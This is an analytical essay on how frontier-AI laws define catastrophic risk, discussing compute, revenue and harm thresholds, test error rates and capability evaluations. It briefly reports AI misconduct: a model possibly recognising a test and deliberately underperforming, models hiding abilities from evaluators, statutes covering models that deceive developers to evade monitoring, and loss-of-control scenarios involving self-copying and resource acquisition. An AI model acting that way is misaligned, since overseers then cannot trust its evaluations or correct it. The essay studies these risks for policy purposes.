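# Can AI Alignment Research Define Catastrophic Risk Precisely Enough, and Soon Enough, for Governments to Act?

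## The question and the argument behind it

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that such a model could help someone kill a great many people or that its developers could lose control of it. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. Any such law has to state which systems it covers. Legislators who want to cover only the dangerous ones need a rule for identifying them, and researchers have not agreed on one.

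An early attempt at such a rule shows the difficulty. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, announced in its founding post that it would seek a federal authority that could license frontier AI development. Its draft definition of frontier AI had several triggers, including a score of 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When a reader on the online forum LessWrong asked why 70, the Center's representative replied that a law needs some concrete definition and that the thresholds did not "exactly pin down" which models could cause a catastrophe. Probably no model of the time could. Llama 2, then the best openly available model, scored 68.9 percent, and the Center had set the threshold just above that because banning anything weaker would achieve little while people could use Llama 2. Another trigger, training on more than a trillion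 tokens (fragments of words), covered nearly all the existing Llama models and could have covered a good deal of hobbyist work. The representative withdrew it during the same discussion.

A test score is easy to check but loosely connected to catastrophe. Some advocates of regulation accept this but argue that research may later produce a better threshold, and that government should now hire the people who will enforce it.

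### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are. "General-purpose" means that developers train the model on broad data and users can apply it to many tasks, from translation to writing software.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. They leave out narrow systems, such as a program for finding toxic molecules, because the harm is intended or at least foreseeable and more targeted law can deal with it. As a first approximation, they suggest looking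 at models trained with some very large amount of computing power, and refining the scope as knowledge improves. They concede that their definition is not precise enough for regulation and that it is unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss, and each law sets its own figures. Misuse could cause such harm. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of a non-expert who designs and makes a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help, and of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale. Loss of control could also cause it, if a system pursues a goal its developers never intended and people cannot stop it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, explains how this might happen. The reward signal in training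 captures the developers' intentions only in part, and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet. A system may therefore behave well in training but pursue something undesirable in a new setting. If it were capable enough, it might acquire money, copy itself across servers or exploit flaws in other software to achieve its goal.

Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have reached no consensus on how exactly such extreme risks arise or how to manage them. This matters to legislators because a threshold based on weapons risk may miss a system that is no use to a terrorist but is hard to control.

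### The people who would have to find the line

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The term "alignment research community" loosely covers these researchers and many people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some work in safety teams inside AI companies, and others in government institutes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes the UK AI Safety Institute's (now the AI Security Institute's) tests of whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological hazards. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test companies' models, and METR focuses particularly on whether a model can act on its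 own or replicate itself. University scientists and non-profit groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make up much of the rest.

The field is small compared with the industry it studies. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI concern safety. The field and the industry also overlap. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, seven of whom listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and one author of the *Science* paper joined Google DeepMind after the group had written the manuscript. Some of the people best placed to find a boundary therefore work for the companies it would bind. The government institutes are more independent of the companies but have little authority over them. LawAI quotes the Seoul Statement of Intent, an agreement between governments on cooperation among these institutes, as describing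 their role as research, testing and guidance, which does not include giving orders to developers.

A boundary needs both capability testing and alignment research. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Alignment research studies whether the model tends to use that ability against the wishes of the people in charge. Bengio and colleagues list these as separate research problems and add a third, the assessment of risk in society, where defences against the same model may be strong or weak.

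Two models can be equally skilled at hacking even if one reliably follows its instructions and the other sometimes pursues its own goals. They would get the same score on a capability test, although the second carries a risk of loss of control that the first does not. The first may still be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and how dangerous depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it. A badly aligned model with weak abilities is unlikely to do more than minor harm. Even complete success in alignment research, in the narrow sense, would therefore answer only part of the legislator's question.

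### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for hiring first and defining later runs as follows.

1. Some feature that people can measure before harm occurs separates the systems that pose catastrophic risk from the rest.
2. Research can find that feature, and tests can apply it with tolerable error.
3. This will happen before such systems are in use.
4. An agency that a government staffs beforehand would act on the finding faster than one it creates afterwards.
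5. The agency would have the legal power and the political backing to act.

Therefore governments should build the agency now and fix the line later.

The first three premises are about AI and science, and the last two are about government. The second premise also involves a political judgment, because it refers to "tolerable error." Any test will sometimes pass a dangerous system and sometimes stop a harmless one. Researchers can estimate how often each mistake occurs, but how many harmless systems a country should hold back to catch one dangerous one is a political choice.

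The conclusion in this form needs all five premises to be true, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The premises are surely not independent, since a clear scientific finding would attract political support, so this figure only illustrates how doubt accumulates.

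In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply that the stakes are so large that preparation would be worth the money even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting it. This argument works for spending on salaries and laboratories, but less well for creating an agency with the power to stop products, because the agency's mistakes would harm other people. Winter and Bullock accordingly confine their proposal to measures that place almost no burden on companies.

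The fourth premise can also hold without the first three. A government might find a trained staff useful after a serious accident even if researchers had not defined any boundary. That would be a good reason to hire one, but a different one from the promise of a precise boundary.

### Who has argued this way

The list of five premises combines claims from different people, some of whom would reject part of it. No single work by the advocates discussed here contains all five.

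The emphasis on capacity comes from the Center for AI Policy. In its founding post, the center gave "building capacity in the US government" as its current focus, and in a version for the Effective Altruism Forum it wrote about people who understand the risks and are ready to shut projects down. On its donations page, it called for a government able to "rapidly identify and respond to" the changing risks of AI, which is close to the fourth premise.

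The Center also expected the threshold to change, and a commenter on the founding post explained why it would have to. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in its training, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result every year. After ten years, training an equally dangerous model would take about a thousandth of the computation (2^10 is 1,024), or roughly 10^24 FLOP. A fixed threshold would by then miss dangerous models, while one low enough to last would soon cover a large share of developers. The Center proposed an expert-led administration that could adapt the definition. It wanted licensing to begin at once, with thresholds set "well before catastrophe" and adjusted afterwards, rather than waiting for a scientific boundary.

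Critics in the same thread doubted that an agency would behave as its designers hoped. One predicted that an authority overseeing thousands of harmless models would either scrutinize them all, making enemies until someone abolished it, or approve them all without real scrutiny. Another expected official safety rules to lag the technology by at least six months even in a national emergency, and by years in ordinary times. The Center's side pointed to a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models and a planned lower tier with only reporting duties. These measures partly address the workload complaint but do little about the delay.

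In December 2024 the Center for AI Policy published an essay on a related objection, that the evidence is still too weak to justify strong regulation. One version of the objection is that nobody has statistics on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The Center replied that geologists foresaw the eruption of Mount St. Helens, after more than a century of quiet, without statistics on reawakening volcanoes. The comparison is only partly fair, because the geologists knew which volcano to watch, and nobody can yet tell legislators which AI model to watch.

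Another version of the objection, closer to the boundary problem, is that government cannot impose specific safety rules while nobody knows what the rules should be. The Center argued that existing tests by METR and Apollo Research are much better than nothing, and that it should be illegal to deploy a billion-dollar model with no safety tests at all. It added that even if the tests were worthless, that would count only against rules on how safe a model must be. Government could still require developers to analyse their models and report their findings, including cybersecurity spending, the number of chips in use and serious incidents, and those reports would supply evidence for later requirements. This bears on the second premise, since researchers and officials cannot calibrate a test on information that companies keep to themselves. The essay argues for reporting duties, but it does not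 propose staffing an agency in advance or claim that a precise line is coming.

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the Center's director, Green-Lowe (2025), came closer to the argument about speed. He conceded that FLOP thresholds might become obsolete and pointed to an office in the Center's model law that would rewrite them. He also estimated that after Congress passes a law, an agency needs several months to hire staff, who then need several more to draft rules. But he argued that regulation need not wait for exact answers, because even one model in a hundred showing dangerous behaviour would be too many. His argument depends on the fourth premise but not the first three. The Center has since closed for lack of funding after two years of advocacy, as it announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

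Bengio and colleagues called for institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, and for requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. They wrote that governments must be prepared to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, and should build the capacity to do so now. But they did not know whether technical work could solve the main safety problems in time, or whether governments could quickly acquire the expertise to evaluate AI reliably, and a precise threshold depends on both. Because of these doubts, they would put the burden on developers to prove their systems safe.

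The closest recent statement, by Winter and Bullock, starts from four assumptions: that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years; that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain; that its military uses make some government oversight necessary; and that the institutions for this will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulation for now while recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and preparing flexible legal powers. None of the four assumptions includes a precise boundary, which makes the position easier to defend than the five-premise version. But someone must still recognize when regulation has become necessary, so the position relies on a looser form of the first three premises. Not everyone accepts that preparation requires a new body. In an Oman Observer opinion article, *Warning lights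 on AI are blinking again*, the former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argued that a council of experts reviewing incidents and near misses could get ahead of the risk without a new agency or statute.

Two other positions compete with this approach. The first is to wait for evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warns that drastic measures against a superintelligence that never arrives would also do harm. The second is to regulate now, using rough thresholds. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a three-tier licensing system for AI developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further and proposes halting dangerous advances in capability until development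 can proceed safely.

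## What a precise boundary is, and the lines laws draw now

The first premise is that AI systems that pose catastrophic risk differ from the rest in some feature that people can measure before harm occurs. A legal line based on such a feature needs to be precise, valid and timely. It is precise if two competent assessors who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict. It is valid if systems above the line are more likely to cause a catastrophe than systems below it. It is timely if someone can apply it before the harm, preferably early enough for the developer to change course.

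A line can have some of these properties without the others. The Center for AI Policy's proposed trigger, a score of 70 percent on the MMLU test of general knowledge, was precise, and a developer could have checked it before release, but a model can score well without being dangerous. A panel of biologists and security experts might identify dangerous models more reliably, but two such panels could easily disagree. After a disaster, investigators with full access to the records could probably agree, correctly, on which system caused it, but that would be too late to prevent it.

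Companies care most about precision, because they need to know whether a law covers them before they commit money. Courts also need it to treat similar cases the same way. Validity and timeliness matter more to the people the law is meant to protect. Much of the disagreement about definitions arises because people want different properties but call them all "clear".

### Bans that name the outcome

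Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. They define it by its outcome, as whatever could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernandez, a technology lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that such a ban cannot work, because regulation of an irreversible harm has to operate before the harm occurs. If the ban defines prohibited systems only by the final outcome, nobody can show that a system is prohibited until that outcome has happened, and after human extinction nobody would be left to enforce the law.

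This is plainly right about a ban on systems that *have* caused a catastrophe, but less clearly right about a ban on systems that *could* cause one, because courts can judge a risk in advance. Reckless driving, for example, is an offence even if the driver hits nobody. But people have long experience of what reckless driving leads to, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Experts for the government and the company could offer very different probabilities, and a judge would have no settled method for choosing between them. A ban on systems that could cause a catastrophe therefore fails mainly because it is imprecise. In practice the result may be much the same, since the parties might still be arguing when the harm occurs.

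A commenter on the post doubted that many proposals define AGI by outcome. Most of those the commenter had seen used training compute or limits on chips, such as a ban on owning more than eight top-end GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad. She said she had meant the language of advocacy, where campaigners sometimes have nothing more specific to offer when a legislator asks what they want to prohibit.

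She proposes instead to regulate precursors, the conditions that make the disaster possible. Existing law often does this. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. Under American export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. She wants AI law to impose strict liability in the same way, so that the authorities would have to prove that a developer had crossed the line but not that it had meant any harm.

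The main model for a precise boundary is nuclear arms control. Governments agreed on a zero-yield standard for nuclear tests, on "significant quantities" of fissile material (8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium), and on limits for missiles that can carry a 500 kg payload 300 km. Nobody tried to ban "whatever weapons might end humanity," Hernandez writes. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb.

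She somewhat overstates what these figures do. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two quantities as benchmarks for inspections. Each is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. A country may hold far more than 8 kg of plutonium for civilian purposes if it accepts safeguards. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. So even in the nuclear case, officials use some of the precise numbers mainly to decide where to look closely, and they judge purpose afterwards. This is less demanding than marking the exact point at which something becomes catastrophic, and an AI threshold might be able to serve the same purpose.

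### Whether the law needs a crisp definition

Legislators may be asking for more precision than law normally requires. The blogger tsvibt raises this possibility in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, wondering "how much this is actually a problem." Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, and courts decide such cases even though nobody can observe either directly. A company founded to blow up a city with a nuclear bomb would presumably be shut down before it bought uranium, even if its staff had so far only done mathematics on a whiteboard. A vague ban on AGI research might also deter people without catching many of them, since most researchers want to publish their work and have their society approve of it.

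But the same post recognizes that a ban would have to be broad enough to cover a general-purpose "scientist" AI whose developers insist that it only thinks and never acts. A developer could use that claim to plausibly deny intending to build AGI.

Hernandez answers that society can tolerate vagueness in ordinary criminal law because it can absorb the errors. If a court confuses manslaughter with murder, the result is tragic for a few people. The threat of prison also discourages people from testing the law's limits. She expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU AI Act instead. The Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but violations are punished mainly with fines, and only once a system is on the market or in use. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and satisfy the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle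 that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. She compares it to corporate tax avoidance, in which multinationals legally achieve perhaps 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent.

The tax example can also support keeping lines vague. A lawyer in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority is much more willing than Western ones to punish companies that walk up to the line. It keeps its lines ambiguous and publishes guidance in answer to companies' questions, but the guidance does not bind it if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. A tax adviser can work out exactly how far a client can go when the line is precise, but not when it is vague. Hernandez doubted that this approach would carry over to AI, because companies could move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Deliberate ambiguity also works only if officials are expert, honest and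 able to see what companies are doing, so it relies on the agency rather than the definition. Anyone who doubts the fourth and fifth premises should find it unattractive.

Clearly defined features can also miss the danger. Another commenter pointed to the former US federal ban on "assault weapons," which identified guns by make and model or by lists of characteristics and prohibited new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The commenter thought the magazine limit made sense because bystanders sometimes stop a gunman while he reloads. But much of the rest of the ban concerned whether a gun looked military, and powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter thought this was why the ban had largely failed to reduce gun violence. In a separate exchange, Hernandez argued that the list of features at least made the law possible to apply. Both can be right, because the list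 made the ban precise even if poorly chosen features made it less valid.

This is a warning for AI law, because lawmakers are under strong pressure to find something they can count. Hernandez predicts that if safety researchers do not define what is dangerous, policymakers will use the most measurable proxy, probably compute, and companies will design around it.

### Whether AI has anything like fissile material

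The nuclear figures work because officials can draw a line near a physical threshold. A given piece of plutonium can sustain a chain reaction only above a certain mass. Plutonium is also hard to make and hide. A commenter who once worked in fields close to national security reported hearing from specialists that the difficulty of building a basic bomb is mostly in obtaining the material without one of the major powers noticing, rather than in designing the weapon.

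The best candidate for an AI equivalent is a very large stock of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. If more computation were the only way to make AI more dangerous, governments could monitor data centres much as inspectors monitor enrichment plants. The same commenter thought this might prove true, and in that case would cap the size of training runs.

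But the commenter also described a second possibility, in which the danger comes from better algorithms. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. About four months after OpenAI announced it, university researchers could add a similar ability to an existing model for under $5,000. An improvement of that kind needs no stockpile and spreads as a research paper or a piece of code, so there is no physical quantity to measure.

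Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as today, but the same number of computing operations will probably produce a much more capable model by then. Physicists could also work out plutonium's critical mass from measurements on small samples. As one commenter observed, nobody knows the critical mass for AGI, and an experiment to find it might create the system that the experimenters were trying to avoid. The analogy is strained because researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models, but they need some reason to think that the next model will behave like a scaled-up version of the last.

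Hernandez would look for the precursors in what a system can do. Her examples are autonomous replication (the system copies itself to other computers and keeps running without help), acquiring resources on a growing scale, and systematic deception. She offers these only as illustrations, without figures. They seem closer to the danger than a chip count is, so they would probably be more valid, but they would be harder to apply consistently. Inspectors who can agree on the weight of a piece of metal might still disagree about whether a model that copied itself once, in a test, with a hint from the tester, can "replicate autonomously."

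One reader proposed that every system count as AGI unless its developer could show it was incapable, for example by training it only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or by staying below a cap on computation. Another objected that by this logic a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon until someone proves otherwise. A third answered that the proof is easy for most things, because no nuclear bomb existed in 1925 and so anything built to a 1925 design is safe. The exchange was partly in jest, but the idea is useful because it may be much easier to say precisely which systems are harmless than which are dangerous. A law could exempt the harmless systems without defining exactly which others are dangerous, though it would still not settle the hardest cases, which are new and highly general models.

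The first premise therefore looks doubtful in its strong form. Nobody has identified a quantity in AI that changes sharply at the point of danger, stays fixed over time and is easy to measure. A weaker form may still hold, in which several imperfect indicators together separate most dangerous systems from most harmless ones. Current laws have started with the indicator that is easiest to measure.

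### The compute, revenue and harm figures in current law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and officials may classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or 10,000 registered business users. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to foreseeable damage, spreading at scale, to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but sets no threshold in deaths or euros.

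Three American states have set a higher compute line and added figures for revenue and harm. California came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives the definitions:

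- A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
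- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

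New York's RAISE Act now uses California's figures for compute, revenue and harm, according to the rewritten text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The original version was also limited to models with more than $100 million in computing costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, but the new definition of a frontier model has no such test. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

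Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 10^26, $500 million, 50-person and $1 billion figures and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

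The later two states largely copied the first, so the agreement among the three is convenient for companies but is not independent evidence that the figures are right. The harm figure was also negotiable. In an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of the same bill, the threshold was more than 100 people, while in the final law it is more than 50. Neither number is based on a scientific finding about where catastrophe begins.

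These laws use a compute figure to set which models they cover. That figure is precise, and it is timely because a frontier developer's duties can begin when training does. The harm figure describes what everyone is trying to prevent, so it is valid almost by definition. But it is an outcome, and before the event two assessors may well disagree about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material." It therefore has the weakness that Hernandez described, although the consequences are milder here because the statutes require developers to assess the risk and publish what they are doing about it, rather than banning anything based on the figure.

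No provision in these laws links 10^26 operations to the ability to kill 50 people. A large developer must define its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describe them in a published framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. In effect, California and the other two states specify when developers must file disclosures but let them decide what level of capability is dangerous.

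One provision comes closer to the precursors that Hernandez wants. All three laws require a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This trigger is timely and probably more valid than compute, though a developer and an official could disagree about how much the risk had increased.

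The revenue figure mostly protects small companies from the cost of complying. A developer that crosses the compute line but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even though low revenue doesn't make its model any safer. The figure is also based on past revenue, so a new company with rich investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and escape the heavier duties until at least the following year.

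### Why compute drifts away from the danger

Compute is attractive because it is easy to estimate in advance. For a standard language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

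That model would be above the European line and below the American one. Two engineers with the same records would get nearly the same answer, even before the developer started training.

Compute is less closely connected to danger. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can generally do more harm, but both patterns have exceptions. A video generator and a text generator may use very different amounts of compute, and the difference may have little to do with how useful either would be to a terrorist. The compute figure also does not reflect who uses a model or what safeguards it has.

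The connection also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year, as a commenter on the Center for AI Policy's founding post supposed, the tenfold gap between the European and American lines represents about three years and four months of progress (2^3.3 ≈ 10). After that, the American laws would no longer cover a new model as capable as the ones they were written to catch. The actual rate is uncertain and differs between tasks, but a slower rate would only delay the problem.

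Developers have also changed how they use computation. They used to put nearly all of it into pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use more for reinforcement learning afterwards and for letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. The American statutes count the computation used for reinforcement learning but not the computation used to answer questions, so the same model can fall on the same side of the line whether it reasons for a second or a day.

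Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, has found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and generally less capable model. Officials who used compute to rank the two by capability would therefore probably have put them in the wrong order. Both models still took vastly more compute than an ordinary company could afford, which suggests that compute can separate the leading developers from everyone else. But it seems to be a poor guide to differences among the leaders, where a boundary for catastrophic risk would probably have to fall.

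A compute threshold may not even stay precise. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the large model's training computation should count toward the small model's total. The same question arises when developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the answer could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A legislature can settle such questions by adopting counting rules, but each rule gives companies another boundary to work around.

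### Other ways to draw the line

A working group of experts considered these problems in a 2025 report for California's governor, and the legislature credited the group's principles in the findings of SB 53. The group pointed out that most risks vary continuously but a threshold divides them at a single point, so two nearly identical models can be treated differently. It identified four things a threshold could measure: the size of the developer, the cost of the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact once in use.

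The right measure for a law depends on its purpose. Legislators who want to spare start-ups can count employees or revenue, while those who worry about misuse should look at test results for the relevant abilities. The group offered the example of lead in children's products, where American law sets a limit of 100 parts per million and laboratories check it. Lead suits a threshold because laboratories measure the substance that causes the harm. A test of an AI's skill at finding software vulnerabilities measures something closer to the harm than compute does, but the harm still depends on who uses the skill and against what.

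The group also asked when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two. Test results arrive only after training, which is too late for any rule about how to train, but outsiders can repeat the tests. A model's impact is the measure closest to the harm, but it becomes visible only after release, which for a catastrophic risk may be after the disaster.

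The group advised against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. It also advised against using compute alone. Compute might work best as a simple first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, similar to how inspectors use the plutonium figures. The group called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but asked which evaluations were trustworthy enough. It said lawmakers should be able to replace whatever measure they chose, as well as adjust its threshold.

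SB 53 partly follows this advice. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. According to the text in AGORA, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. But the stated aim is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development," and a review could fully achieve that without identifying which frontier models are dangerous.

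If the frontier is what matters, a law could define it by capability instead of compute. It could cover every model at least as capable as the best model was a year earlier. The threshold would then rise automatically as the technology improved, and nobody would have to guess how efficient algorithms will become. But the law would need an agreed way to rank models by capability, and rankings change with the choice of tests. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law would cover their models, because that would depend partly on what competitors had released.

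The larger problem is that a relative line moves with the leading models, and the danger may not move with it. Suppose that a model released this year can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. In two years it may be well behind the frontier and outside the law, yet it will give the same help, and many more people may be able to run it. The California legislature recognized this in SB 53, which includes a finding, in AGORA's copy, that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that additional legislation may then be necessary. A relative line makes more sense for dangers that nobody has anticipated, since those will probably appear first in the newest models. Vaccines, software patches and other defences may also have improved by the time an older capability becomes common, but the definition does nothing to bring that about.

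### What an imperfect line does to a hundred models

Since no available measure tracks the danger perfectly, a law has to live with errors, and their size can be surprising. Imagine 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, both for dangerous models and for harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model | Total |
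|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Only 32 percent of the flagged models are dangerous (4.5 out of 14), although the test is right nine times out of ten. Harmless models are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are dangerous models. The test also misses one dangerous model in ten.

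The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the chance that the test flags a dangerous one and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one, then the share of flagged models that are dangerous is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.05, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this gives 0.045 / 0.14, or 0.32. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, just 8 percent of the models flagged by the same test would be dangerous. If five in a hundred were dangerous and the test were 99 percent accurate, the figure would be 84 percent.

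A perfectly precise test could produce these results. Every laboratory that ran it might flag the same 14 models, even though nine or ten of them would be harmless. Agreement between assessors shows that a test is consistent, but people can easily mistake it for evidence that the test is correct.

A regulator could run a second test on the 14 flagged models. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 4 dangerous models and 1 harmless one, so about four in five of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But requiring a model to fail both tests would miss nearly one dangerous model in five, about twice as many as the first test alone. Flagging models that fail *either* test would miss fewer dangerous models but raise many more false alarms. The two tests' errors would probably overlap, though, because a model that hides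 an ability from one may hide it from the other, and the second test would then add less.

Which mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer only has to answer questions and allow further testing, nine or ten false alarms are a modest burden to accept for finding four or five dangerous models. If the law bans every flagged model, the public loses about two harmless models for each dangerous one it avoids, and the companies affected will have good grounds to complain. A rough line can therefore justify further testing even when it is far too inaccurate to justify a ban. To decide whether a particular test can support a ban or only further testing, a legislature would need the test's actual error rates and the share of all models that are dangerous. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody yet has reliable real ones.

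## Measuring whether a system has a dangerous capability

The second premise is that researchers can find the feature that makes an AI system dangerous and test for it with tolerable error. They have made the most progress with dangerous capabilities, meaning harmful things that a model can do or help a person do, so this is where research is most likely to supply a precise boundary. The largest developers have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of these capabilities.

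### From a feared harm to a verdict

An evaluation starts from a feared harm, such as an epidemic that someone has caused deliberately. The evaluators write a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what they would have to do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages: planning it, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker who has to complete every stage succeeds with probability

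P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing those before it.

The formula helps evaluators decide which capabilities to look for. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack properly and a 1 percent chance of delivering it. An AI model that makes the planning certain would only double the overall chance of success, while one that raises the chance of delivery to 10 percent would multiply it by ten. Anterola and colleagues think the main barriers today are acquisition, preparation and delivery, which depend on materials and practical skill as well as information. They add that an attacker can sometimes choose between several routes through a stage, which makes that stage easier than it would be with any one route alone.

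The evaluators then need a task that stands in for the capability. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people start epidemics, so biologists write exam questions or set harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. On one such exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. These scores don't show whether a model's answers would help someone with no laboratory experience.

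Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may switch off the safeguards that make it refuse requests, give it software tools and let it work for longer. If they put in too little effort, a capable model can look harmless. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, models did up to 59 percent better when evaluators raised the models' limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

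Finally, someone has to choose the score that counts as dangerous. Anthropic chose doubled scores as a warning sign in trials that compared people's work on laboratory protocols with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the cut-off. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and had no published confidence intervals, so all of these differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. Nobody has shown that danger begins at a factor of two, so the cut-off would be a convention even if the measurements were perfect.

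### How three companies word their thresholds

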